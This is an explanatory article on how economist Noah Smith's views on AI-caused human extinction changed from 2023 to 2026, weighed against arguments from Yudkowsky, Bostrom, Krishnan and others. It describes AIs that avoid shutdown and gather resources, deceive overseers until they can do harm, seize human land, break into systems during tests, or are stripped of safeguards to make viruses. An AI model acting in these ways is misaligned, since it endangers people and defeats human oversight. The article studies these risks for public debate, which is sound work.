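# Noah Smith on whether AI will destroy humanity: his 2023 skepticism and how it changed

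## Noah Smith and his 2023 argument that chatbots cannot end humanity

Noah Smith is an American economist who writes Noahpinion, a widely read newsletter on economics, technology and politics. He taught finance at Stony Brook University and wrote a column for Bloomberg before the newsletter became his main work. Since 2023 he has addressed several times whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and his answer has changed. In March 2023 he saw no way for existing AI to do so. In late 2025 he thought that even an AI far more capable than people would probably leave them alone. In early 2026 he put the chance of an AI-caused collapse of civilization at about ten percent.

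The debate Smith joined in 2023 grew out of ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It lets people converse with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, including computer code. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had more than a million users, according to Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*. Microsoft soon added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and in February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose asked it about its "shadow self." According to The Atlantic (2023), the chatbot produced lines about wanting to be free and powerful and, after some goading from Roose, described stealing nuclear launch codes, creating a new virus and making people argue until they killed one another.

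Some people in and around the technology industry took the new chatbots as a sign that disaster was close. The most prominent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had been writing about AI for some two decades. He worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the mental work humans can, and about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. He thinks nobody knows how to achieve alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behavior match what people intend or value. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that training alone cannot achieve this, because a powerful AGI will meet problems unlike any in its training data and because people cannot see into its workings well enough to check it. In his 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for shutting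 down all large training runs.

In this debate, existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilization never recovers. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, by which some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilization.

Smith published *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, subtitled "It's just a chatbot, dude," on or just before March 8, 2023, the date of the first reader comments. In it he called himself "very anti-doomer in general" because he thought exaggerated risks draw attention away from real ones. He did not think fear of AI was doing such harm yet, since so few people shared it. He said he wrote the piece for fun, because he was right, and to calm readers who had a nagging worry that a superior intelligence was about to wipe them out.

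### Why an LLM is not an AGI

Smith first considered what AGI means. People usually define it with a list of abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning. He found this unhelpful because any dispute about a particular AI then becomes an old philosophical dispute about those words. Instead, he looked at where the idea came from. People took humans as the model of general intelligence and imagined a computer program that does everything a human does, only better, and also controls whatever computers control. The examples came from science fiction, including HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet from the *Terminator* films.

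Smith thought this origin misleads people when they meet an LLM. We judge how clever strangers are by talking to them, which works with humans because a person who converses well can usually also tell fact from fiction and look after their own long-term interests. The AIs built by 2023 did not combine abilities in this way. An LLM could hold a conversation but could not do physics, play Go or make art, and engineers had to use a different model for those tasks. Smith compared the effect to the old gag with a fake hand in a sleeve, where people see the hand and assume there is an arm.

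Smith also argued that LLMs lack autonomy. In his view, humans act spontaneously because they constantly receive input from sights, sounds, conversations and their own thoughts. An LLM takes in a narrow kind of input, and only when a person supplies it. Running one continuously would be expensive, and Smith saw no reason to expect it to produce anything but more text. It also could not deal with a banking system or change its internet address unless engineers built and trained it to do exactly that.

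The bank and the internet address come from a disaster scenario that Smith quoted in order to rebut it. The source he quoted credited part of the scenario to Yudkowsky. In it, a group of AIs steals millions from a bank, poses as a research body to trick a laboratory into making a deadly organism, and pays someone to release it, which kills half of humanity. Yudkowsky's own version, in *AGI ruin*, instead imagines a mind of very great cognitive power with internet access. This mind orders material from a commercial laboratory by email and gets an unsuspecting person to finish the job. Yudkowsky meant this as a lower bound on what such a mind could do. Smith was correct that no chatbot of 2023 could carry out either plan, but Yudkowsky had not claimed that one could, as Smith acknowledged near the start of his post.

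The more serious weakness is Smith's "unless," which allowed that engineers could supply most of what he listed as missing. They soon tried. Within weeks *AI #5*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, noted a "task-driven autonomous agent" that used GPT-4, OpenAI's newest LLM. Given an objective, it created tasks for itself and performed them. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little or no human direction. Early agents were far from able to rob a bank. But Smith had written that nobody knew how to give an LLM autonomy at all, and someone had now made a start with GPT-4, a search tool and a kit for connecting LLMs to other software. He revised this part of his thinking in early 2026, when agents had become far more capable.

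### Six ways for humanity to die

In the second half of the post Smith asked whether an LLM might end humanity without being an AGI. He worked backwards from the outcome and listed the ways in which the human race could die within a fairly short time:

- nuclear war
- bioweapons
- other catastrophic weapons of mass destruction, a heading under which he put asteroid strikes
- mass suicide
- extermination by robots
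- major environmental catastrophe

He reasoned that an LLM could start a nuclear war only if its text somehow fired the weapons, or if the officer with the launch codes asked a chatbot for advice and took it. He thought this arrangement was so silly that a human was more likely to launch the missiles unaided. A country that put an AI in charge would almost certainly use a program that works on inputs other than text. Smith thought this danger was worth worrying about, but that LLMs did not add to it. He considered only an AI that humans had put in control. One reader described a more plausible route, in which someone breaks into a country's warning systems and fakes an attack to provoke a real one. Because LLMs write code, the post needed an argument about hacking, but it has none apart from the remark about banks.

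Smith's claim about robots was already wrong when he made it. He argued that robots do not act by reading text, so an LLM can tell a human to do things but cannot tell a robot. A reader replied with three counterexamples. In 2022, Google had used a system called SayCan to show that an LLM could enable a robot to follow high-level commands. In February 2023, Microsoft had used an LLM to write control code for a drone. Two days before the reader's comment, Google had released PaLM-E, a model that combines language with other inputs to direct a robot. The same reader admitted that these systems mostly followed orders, so Smith's doubts about autonomy still stand.

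Smith found the risk from weapons harder to dismiss, and conceded that an LLM could probably teach terrorists or rogue states how to make them. But he argued that an LLM can teach only what its makers scraped from the web, books or papers, so a determined search of the literature would turn up the same method. He saw the LLM as a faster search engine, and thought that although terrorists might get their answer twice as fast, this would make no difference to existential risk. He added that chatbots invent facts so often that terrorists who relied on them might well blow themselves up.

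This reasoning holds only if an LLM just repeats what it has read. That same week, Grunewald (2023) objected in *Against LLM Reductionism* to describing LLMs as "just" look-up tables or autocomplete engines, and cited evidence that they can learn general algorithms. A system that can do this may also explain and combine what it has read, which would most help people who lack the training to search the literature themselves. It is less clear how much danger follows from this. One of Smith's readers argued that no intelligence could design a world-ending pathogen by reasoning alone, because the work would require many new experiments, which would arouse suspicion. That is a better defense of Smith's conclusion than the comparison with search engines, and it does not depend on LLMs staying weak.

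Smith also considered whether LLMs might talk people into destroying themselves through war, terrorism, mass suicide or ruin of the environment. He thought this technically possible but unlikely, since the LLM would have to act on its own. His main reply was that humans already do this to each other. Cults, drugs, despots, online trolling and depression all drive people to self-destructive acts. If the safeguards on nuclear weapons or pathogens cannot withstand these influences, he argued, some zealot will defeat them sooner or later, with or without LLMs. He concluded that governments should make command systems robust to human craziness and error rather than try to slow down AI.

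The advice about command systems is sound whatever one thinks of LLMs. The argument for ignoring LLMs is weaker, because an existing danger can still grow. Suppose human persuaders alone create a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year, or about 10 percent over a century. If artificial persuaders raised the yearly chance to one in a hundred, the chance over a century would be about 63 percent. Safeguards are unstable in Smith's sense in both cases, but people have far longer to repair them in the first.

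Smith also argued that a rogue LLM would have to destroy humanity as one of its first harmful acts. If it began by persuading people to bet all their money on GameStop shares or to cut off a leg, organizations would hear of it and be on guard. Bing's chatbot gives this some support, since a few alarming conversations with it made news around the world. But the argument depends on early failures being visible and on people responding to them by restricting the technology. An AI that behaved well until it could do serious harm would give no such warning.

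### The dispute over whether LLMs lead to AGI

Smith's reassurance applied only to LLMs. He wrote that AGI might one day exist and "might indeed kill us all." He called that risk "deeply unknowable and inestimable" because nobody can predict a mind much cleverer than their own, just as his pet rabbits cannot predict him when he takes them to the vet. In his view, a superintelligence might exterminate humanity or might prefer to smoke weed and play Xbox. He saw no way to assign probabilities to the two and did not offer a P(doom). In one sentence near the end, he also conceded that an autonomous AI with many functions might be able to destroy humanity even if it fell short of AGI.

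Many commenters thought Smith had refuted a position that nobody held. One objected that no serious writer on AI safety feared the chatbots of 2023. According to this commenter, LLMs worried such writers by showing how fast the field was moving, how competition pushed large companies into risky moves, and how hard it was to control an AI's behavior. Another commenter said LLMs were a milestone on the way to more powerful AIs and might trigger more investment.

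Smith replied that he knew the main concern was AGI, but he had met enough people frightened by the progress of LLMs, particularly "Evil Bing", that he wanted to calm them down. He also argued that LLMs differ in kind from AGI. In his view, calling them a milestone toward AGI assumes that both lie on a single scale of intelligence, and he did not believe intelligence works that way.

The charge that nobody held the view is a little unfair, since some laypeople were frightened and Smith said he was writing for them. On whether LLMs were a step toward AGI, his own words support the readers' side. He had written that engineers might reach AGI by combining many specialized AIs with a good method for choosing among them. A reader then asked him about Toolformer, a language model that calls on outside software for tasks it does badly, and Smith agreed that it was a step toward that kind of AI.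 The reader replied that this was how LLMs bring AGI closer. Another commenter pointed out that LLMs had learned to translate although nobody had trained them to, which undercuts the claim that each new ability needs its own team and its own model.

Smith could still have been right that LLMs were a dead end, since nothing known in March 2023 ruled it out. One commenter recalled that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought they might draw money away from the research that would succeed. But the possibility that LLMs lead nowhere is much less reassuring than the absence of any plausible way for them to end humanity, which Smith had promised.

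### Rohit Krishnan's equation

Smith later added a note to the post recommending an article by Rohit Krishnan, which Smith said expressed his own ideas much better than he had. The article was probably *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, which draws together Krishnan's earlier writing on the subject. Krishnan writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon and, according to his Freethink contributor page, *Rohit Krishnan*, is an engineer and economist who once ran a hedge fund.

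Krishnan took as his model the equation that the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. Drake multiplied together the conditions that such a civilization must meet. Krishnan did the same for a dangerous AI:

Scary AI = I × A1 × A2 × U1 × U2 × A3 × S × D × F

Each letter stands for the probability of one condition.

| Factor | Condition | Krishnan's reasoning |
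|---|---|---|
| I | Real intelligence | Computers may be nearing the brain's raw capacity, but nobody knows what training data it takes |
| A1 | Goals of its own | ChatGPT only reacts and shows no motives |
| A2 | Ability to act in the world | AIs still get history, physics and causality wrong; work with robots may correct this |
| U1 | Beyond human control | People already cannot say why complex programs do certain things |
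| U2 | No rivals of its kind | Competing AIs might hold each other in check |
| A3 | Alien morality | An AI that humans train may pick up enough of human morality |
| S | Self-improvement | Without it, an AI faces limits like those of a human villain |
| D | Deception | People could see the intent of an AI that cannot deceive, and switch it off |
| F | Fast development | With enough time, people could test and correct the AI |

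Multiplying many probabilities gives a small number. If every condition had a 50 percent chance, the result would be about 0.2 percent. Krishnan's own estimate was well below most others, and he told readers to put in their own numbers.

Multiplying the nine probabilities in this way is valid only if the conditions are independent, which Krishnan assumed. He admitted, however, that for an extremely capable AI they would all tend to occur together. Each factor after the first should then be the chance of that condition given the earlier ones, so the second is the chance that an AI has its own goals given that it is intelligent. If the first condition has a 50 percent chance and each later one a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the product is about 22 percent, roughly a hundred times the earlier figure. Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary. Krishnan mentioned the argument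 that several AGIs might cooperate, in which case the lack of a rival would not matter, though he regarded this as speculation.

Krishnan's equation still improves on Smith's post. Smith treated lack of autonomy as inherent to LLMs, whereas Krishnan treated goals and the ability to act as quantities that can rise as engineers build new systems, and that a reader can revise one at a time. Krishnan also made deception a separate variable, and Smith's argument about early warnings depends on it. Krishnan did not think anyone could work out in advance how to align an autonomous and intelligent AI; people would have to learn by building and handling such systems, much as they raise a child. He began the article thinking that concerns about AI safety seemed silly, and reported that just writing out the variables had made him "vastly more sympathetic" to the people who held them.

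## 2024 to 2025: why he expected a superintelligence to live peacefully with humans

Smith returned to the subject in a 2024 Noahpinion post, *How I would regulate AI*. He did not expect to be "facing off with Skynet anytime soon." But people have used almost every powerful new technology destructively, so he thought it made sense to ask how regulation could make an AI catastrophe less likely. He was not very hopeful, because regulators can seldom tell what will make a technology safer before it has done any harm. He thought it fairly likely that rules would slow AI down and still miss the real dangers. He therefore approved of the light regulation in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Its main protection against existential risk was a requirement to test the safety of models such as those behind ChatGPT.

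Smith had more doubts about SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have imposed safety requirements on the developers of large models and made them liable for part of the damage if a model caused havoc. The bill required developers to know what a model could and could not do before they trained it, which Smith did not think was possible. He pointed out that GPT-4 had been out for over a year and still nobody knew whether the right villain could cause a catastrophe with it. He predicted that companies would promise total safety and that nobody would be able to check. The legislature passed an amended version in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it covered the most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

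Smith's objection to the bill is reasonable, but it also weakens his reassurance that AI companies were already trying hard to limit the risks on their own. A company that cannot find out what its model can do will have the same trouble whether it checks voluntarily or because a law requires it.

### Fear of doing anything for the first time

On December 15, 2025, Smith published *My thoughts on AI safety* after some AI safety researchers drew him into a discussion at a Christmas party. He had never expected to have anything to add on superintelligence, because the question seemed unknowable. He compared it to ants five million years ago asking what humans, who did not yet exist, would do to their anthills in 2025. He was astonished that the researchers found his ideas novel.

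He began with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody should build a superintelligence. It reminded Smith of a line by the science fiction writer Gregory Benford, "Never do anything for the first time." Smith wrote that people can imagine many technologies causing unforeseen catastrophes, including synthetic biology, social media and video games. He added that even universal literacy and lower child mortality may have doomed humanity to dwindle away, since people now have fewer children. In his view, a species that let such fears stop it would never have moved from hunting and gathering to farming. He granted that a superintelligence might kill everyone, and that people who wanted to be absolutely sure it never would should probably have anyone trying to build one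 arrested, but he preferred to see how far technology could take humanity.

This is a good answer to someone who would ban a technology because disaster is conceivable. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that disaster is the likely result of building a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they give specific reasons for it. Farming spread over thousands of years, and when one village's crops failed, the rest of humanity survived. But Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

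### Why a superintelligence would leave people alone

Smith put most of his argument behind a paywall, so readers without a subscription have to piece it together from the free opening and from what he said elsewhere. Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's economics blog, published several paragraphs, apparently from the same post, as *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025). Smith also debated the subject with the technology entrepreneur Liron Shapira on Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, in an episode released on January 5, 2026. He later summarized his position in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* and in a second interview with Shapira.

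Smith's first argument was that a "computer god" with a fundamentally alien mind would be unlikely to kill people "because it has so little reason to kill us," as he told Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*.

Smith thought that an AI could get rid of humanity without endangering its own future only if it controlled everything that goes into making more AI, including mines, refineries, chip factories, data centers, and robot manufacturing. An AI advanced enough for this, he thought, would already understand that peaceful coexistence is "a better long-term bet than genocide," because both sides can gain from dealing with each other. His evidence was that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he "sort of" expected the same of smarter AI.

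Smith also expected many superintelligences, or "multiple gods," as he told Shapira. No AI company had established a monopoly, even briefly. If one AI turned on people, they could probably call in another to help, though he admitted that the AIs might collude.

A superintelligence could still find a use for all the world's water, energy, land and minerals, and leave none for us. Smith's answer, which Marginal Revolution quoted, relies on a concept from economics. Economists usually assume "local nonsatiation," which means that whatever a consumer has, some slightly different bundle of goods would please that consumer more. A consumer who does reach the best possible bundle is at a "bliss point" and has no use for anything more. Smith argued that an AI able to rewrite its utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome, could give itself a bliss point that was easy to reach.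 It would then have no need to use up the universe's resources. He suggested this as an alignment technique, because a fairly smart AI that was allowed to modify its own goals might turn itself into a "harmless stoner."

Smith thought humanity was already moving in this direction, as rich societies shift their spending from goods to services. He went too far in concluding that people burden the planet less and less as they get richer. The United Nations Environment Programme reported in 2024 that global extraction of raw materials had tripled in five decades. He also wanted to reduce competition between people and AI by developing outer space, which is far less hostile to computers and robots than to humans. Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos were already trying to put data centers there.

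In the first debate, Smith put the chance of total extinction at 0.1 percent, and he accepted that figure when Shapira repeated it in the second. He added that he would perhaps have said one percent for the collapse of civilization, since humans are hard to kill off entirely. He conceded that people estimate small probabilities badly, but said this one felt small to him. A 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people is still an expected loss of eight million lives.

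Smith had always assumed, though, that something posthuman would one day replace humans as the leading intelligence. He hoped for a future like the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs run civilization and look after humans, who are no longer of much use.

### Intelligence, goals and power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main objections to this view well before Smith wrote, in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at finding ways to reach an end, could go with more or less any final goal. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI could understand human morality and have no interest in following it. Commenters on the LessWrong essay *Varieties of doom* quote the passage in which Bostrom grants that an AI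 may understand "that this is not what we meant." In his view, this understanding does not help unless the AI's goal is to do what we meant.

Bostrom also argued for instrumental convergence, building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips can both do more with additional energy and computing power, and neither can do anything once it is switched off. So both have a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. This directly addresses Smith's point about motive, because an AI could have a reason to act against people without being hostile to them, if they are using land and energy that it could use. Yudkowsky adds that people who can build one superintelligence might build another, which gives the first a reason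 to stop them.

These arguments assume that a superintelligence has goals at all. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, treats this as the opening premise of the case for existential risk and gives some reasons to believe it. Goal-directed behavior is useful and therefore worth paying for, and training may produce it unintentionally. But Grace was listing holes in the case, and it is fair to question how strongly goal-directed such systems would be. Soares worries about which goals training would produce. Interviewed by Greenberg (2025) in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, he discussed the "alien drives" that may emerge in AIs because engineers grow them rather than craft them piece by piece.

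The orthogonality thesis is about which kinds of mind are possible, and it leaves open which kinds engineers will build. AIs that learn from human writing and feedback may well pick up human values more often than minds drawn at random from all possible ones would. Smith needs something like this to be true, but it would make the way people train AIs the source of reassurance, rather than the AIs' intelligence.

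### Would an AI choose to be a stoner?

Smith and Shapira disagreed most directly about self-modification. Shapira did not believe that an AI built without good goals would change itself into a good or even a harmless one. Omohundro and Bostrom had given the standard reason, that an agent judges a proposed change to its goals by its current goals. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone and so would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, however happy it would make him.

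The same reasoning applies to Smith's AI. It could replace its present utility function, U, with a new one, V, that a single paperclip satisfies completely. Under V, it would reach its bliss point almost at once. But it has to decide while it still has U, so it compares how many paperclips there will be under each. Since V would make it stop working, it keeps U. Smith skipped this step when he assumed the AI would want to be easily satisfied.

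Smith could be right about an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, because tampering with the signal would achieve exactly what it wants. Researchers call this wireheading, and Smith's stoner illustrates it well. People do something similar with drugs, and real AIs may be as inconsistent as people are. But even a contented AI has reason to keep others from cutting off its reward. If it were 99.9 percent sure of staying at its bliss point, it could still want more guards and backup power to become 99.99 percent sure, even though it wants no more bliss.

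Engineers could also give an AI modest goals from the start. The LessWrong essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* argues that a roughly human-level AI would perform just as well if it cared only about, for example, the quality of its code. This supports Smith's idea that a useful AI need not want everything. The essay also concedes that this protection weakens as AIs approach superintelligence, because people will want them to act on a much broader scope. Companies have little use for a stoner AI and would presumably replace it with one that kept working. Even if most of the many superintelligences Smith expects are easily satisfied, the few that are not will gather the resources.

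### Peace among humans and the value of human land

Some evidence from humans supports a link between intelligence and peacefulness. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) had groups of people play repeated games for money, and the groups with higher intelligence scores cooperated far more in the long run. The effect was strong in games where a player could gain now by cheating but lose later. This suggests that smarter players cooperate because they are better at seeing that a partner they cheat today will not cooperate tomorrow. But that reason to cooperate holds only while the partner is worth keeping and able to retaliate, and a superintelligence that controlled its own mines and factories might not need us.

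People also share empathy and a long history of living in groups, and a correlation found among humans may depend on those traits. How humans treat other species is a closer comparison, and that record is mixed. Rich countries protect forests and wildlife that they once destroyed, as Smith pointed out to Shapira, but they also raise and kill billions of animals a year for food. Smith's comparison to ants is not reassuring either, because people build roads over anthills without any hostility to ants.

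Smith himself raised another awkward case in Noahpinion, where he called an AI takeover a very direct analogy to what European settlers did to Native Americans. The settlers came from richer societies, and many of them traded with Native Americans for a time. They could have continued, but they took the land because it was worth more to them than the trade.

Economists since David Ricardo have known that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Smith relies on this principle of comparative advantage when he predicts well-paid jobs for humans in a world of superintelligence. It takes for granted that each side keeps what it owns. Let G be what an AI gains from trading with people, R the value to it of the land and energy they use, and C the cost of taking these by force. Taking them pays if

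R − C > G

Comparative advantage shows only that G is more than zero. If R is 100, C is 10 and G is 5, the AI gains 90 by force and 5 by trade. Yudkowsky made the same objection in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, noting that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage does not stop people from sending horses to glue factories.

Horses are a fair test of Smith's argument. The United States had more than 20 million of them in the 1910s and only a few million by 1960, after tractors and cars had made their labor nearly worthless. Smith told Shapira that there are now a lot more horses than there used to be, which is true if counted from the low point. Their numbers recovered because people like horses. In Noahpinion, Smith had taken the danger of a similar human decline seriously enough to propose a regulation that would reserve resources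 for human use. Such a regulation could help a great deal as long as AIs obey the law, but it cannot make a superintelligence peaceful.

His other suggestions are stronger because they change R or C. An AI that is easily satisfied, or that has moved into space, has less to gain from our land. If R falls from 100 to 12, the AI gains only 2 by force and prefers to trade. Rival AIs might raise C by defending people, perhaps because each fears that a stronger AI will treat it the same way. But they might instead agree on how to divide what they take from us, much as European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where no Africans were represented.

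Yudkowsky doubts that the abundance of space would save us. The Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by leaving us our share. But he observed that the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and its owner will not give you $77 just because you ask. On the other side, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that when an AI would give up so little, even a very slight concern for humans could be enough for it to leave us our share. The only reason I find in Smith's account for an AI to have that concern is its intelligence.

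### Uncertainty and the 0.1 percent

In March 2023 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accused Tyler Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy." Cowen had argued that nobody can predict where AI will lead and that we should go ahead with it anyway. Alexander objected that people who have no idea what will happen are not entitled to assume things will be fine. If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching Earth, the outcome would be extremely uncertain, and we would still have good reason to worry.

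Smith came close to this fallacy when he answered Yudkowsky and Soares by listing other things that might destroy us. His argument for coexistence avoids it, because he gave reasons why a superintelligence would be peaceful, and they could be right. Alexander's criticism applies better to Smith's confidence in those reasons. In the same post, Smith wrote that "we can't really know what it would want to do." Suppose he was 90 percent confident in his reasons, and that a superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of wiping us out if they were wrong. The risk of extinction would be at least one percent, ten times his estimate. To reach 0.1 percent on the same assumption, he would have to be about 99 percent confident.

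## Early 2026: how AI agents raised his estimate of catastrophe to ten percent

Two months after predicting that a superintelligence would coexist peacefully with people, Smith sounded much gloomier in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026). He published the post on February 13, the day after his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger. A tiger would have killed him, he wrote, which is why people keep pets weaker than themselves. Nobody had ever needed to apply this principle to intelligence. But AI could now win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write software with little help, and he expected humans to lose their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth within a couple of years, if they hadn't already. He thought it made no difference whether AI "really" thinks, since a submarine outruns any fish without paddling fins. He concluded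 that living with AI would be like "sleeping next to a tiger" for the rest of our lives.

Readers asked what had changed his mind, and a few days later he gave two answers in Noahpinion. The first was that his rabbit was sick and he had been in a bad mood, so he had described the posthuman future, which he had long expected, more glumly than usual. He pointed out that even the gloomy post ended with the hope that superintelligence would save people from low fertility, fascist overlords and the end of human-driven scientific discovery.

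His second answer was a real change of view, because he had become much more worried than in 2023 that an AI catastrophe would kill people rather than leave them "comfortably impotent." The tiger is a poor image for this fear, since a tiger attacks of its own accord, whereas Smith now feared an AI that would kill because a person had told it to.

### What he got wrong about LLMs

Smith thought his 2023 post would have been correct if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs." A chatbot only talks to people, while an LLM can also write code, because code is a language. Code is easier to learn than English because a computer can check whether a program works. An LLM that writes and runs code can act on anything software controls. Smith had not foreseen vibe-coding, in which a person asks for software in plain language and an AI writes code that people read little of, if any. He admitted that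 he probably should have foreseen it, although it depended on technical advances that came after his post.

He also defended himself by comparing his 2023 scenarios with Yudkowsky's, in which an AI emails an order to a laboratory. Both involved biology, but Yudkowsky's AI placed the order and recruited a helper itself, while Smith's LLM only taught a terrorist who did everything else. Smith later said he had missed this difference.

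By late 2026, AI systems had done most of what Smith thought LLMs could not do. He had written that nobody knew how to make them autonomous. *AI #157: Burn the Boats*, a 2026 issue of a weekly newsletter, reported an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had a "50%-time-horizon" of about 14.5 hours. This means it succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR called the measurement extremely noisy, with a plausible range from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test. Smith was closer to the truth about spontaneity, since agents work alone for a long time but usually because someone has given them a job.

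He had also said that an LLM could not deal with a bank's systems or change its internet address unless engineers specifically trained it to do so. General-purpose agents now create websites and operate ordinary software without site-specific training. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests.

Smith's claim that LLMs could not do physics, and that each kind of problem needed its own model, has proved badly wrong. General-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, working in ordinary language, reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad. By February 2026, Smith noted that AI had solved difficult open problems in mathematics on its own and could get A's in graduate school classes.

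The claim that LLMs cannot direct robots was wrong from the start, and Google DeepMind has since built versions of its Gemini model that turn what a robot sees and hears into movements. But robots remain far behind software, and Smith still relied on that gap in 2026.

### Why he fears a virus more than robots or hunger

Smith did not expect robots to exterminate humanity soon. He wrote in Noahpinion that AI would need people to act for it in the physical world for years to come, and that it lacked the long-term memory to survive without them. He thought that by the time it overcame these limits, it would be smart enough to prefer coexistence.

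Smith saw another danger in vibe-coding, which he compared to E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops," where most of humanity starves after the machine that looks after everyone breaks down. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and AI will soon write that software. A hostile AI could disable it, and people might be unable to repair it if they had stopped learning to code by then. Smith saw this as an example of a familiar problem, in which a system becomes so efficient that it has no slack, as happened with supply chains before Covid.

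He thought the whole human population would begin to starve within a few weeks, which is too fast. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization puts world cereal stocks at about 30 percent of a year's use, and many farmers in poor countries use little software. Losing a harvest across the rich world would still be a disaster.

Smith cited a randomized trial by Anthropic as evidence that people might lose the skill to step in. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to work with a Python library, a package of ready-made code, that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant and the others coded by hand. On a quiz about what they had just done, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Smith quoted this 17 percent difference, which Anthropic described as nearly two letter grades. The AI group was not significantly faster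 either. But the trial measured what people had learned minutes after a single task, so it supports Smith's worry about beginners more than his prediction that, ten years from now, there may not be enough programmers to get the tractors running again.

Smith did not put this danger first, because people could probably get one of the many competing AIs he expected to repair the software.

Smith's top concern was a pandemic started by one person. In his scenario, someone who wants humanity dead removes the safeguards from a powerful AI and tells it to create and release deadly viruses. Competition between AIs helps much less here, because nobody can recall a spreading virus the way a second AI can rewrite faulty software.

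Smith asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about the danger, and all its recommendations included keeping humans involved in biology research. He doubted that laboratories around the world would do so if full automation made them faster. In his view, economic pressure will push people out of any field where data is plentiful, results are easy to verify and nothing physical slows the work down. Virology, unlike programming, fits this description poorly, because researchers can verify a virus's properties only through slow physical experiments. By Smith's reasoning, virology should therefore be one of the later fields in which AI replaces people.

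### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

Smith's main evidence about viruses was a 2025 test by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio and two universities. With the help of virologists, they wrote 322 very difficult questions about what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent.

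This result also casts doubt on the part of the 2023 post that Smith still defended, his argument that a chatbot could teach terrorists nothing they couldn't find with a determined search. The test involved answering questions, as a chatbot does, and o3 scored about twice as high as virologists who were allowed to search the internet. But a high score does not show that an untrained person could use the advice.

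Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing this, and in both the comparison group had the internet but no LLM. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) was a randomized trial in which 153 beginners attempted tasks related to work with viruses in a real laboratory. Only 5.2 percent of those with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

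Smith's comparison with a search engine was therefore wrong for work on paper, but nobody has yet shown that it was wrong for lab work. The laboratory trial offers little reassurance. Hong and colleagues used mid-2025 models, which are now well behind the best. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

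Skeptics emphasize these practical difficulties. Laboratory work takes skills learned by practice, and a design that looks deadly on a computer may not work in a living body. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. GPT-5.2 similarly told Smith that AI does not yet replace experiments, but added that an attacker would not need the hundred viruses he had imagined, since one could be enough for a global catastrophe.

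Smith's scenario assumes that robots do the laboratory work, so beginners' lack of skill is not an obstacle. Its likelihood then depends on how soon robotic laboratories become common and whether they check what customers order. Smith wrote that he was no expert in biology and planned to ask people who were.

### Chatbot, genie, god

Smith explained his new estimate in his second debate with Shapira, which Doom Debates released on March 17, 2026. He now expected AI to develop in three stages, which he called "Chatbot, genie, God." A chatbot talks. A genie is highly intelligent and can work for a long time without supervision, but it has no lasting will of its own and does what its user orders. A god is a superintelligence with stable aims of its own.

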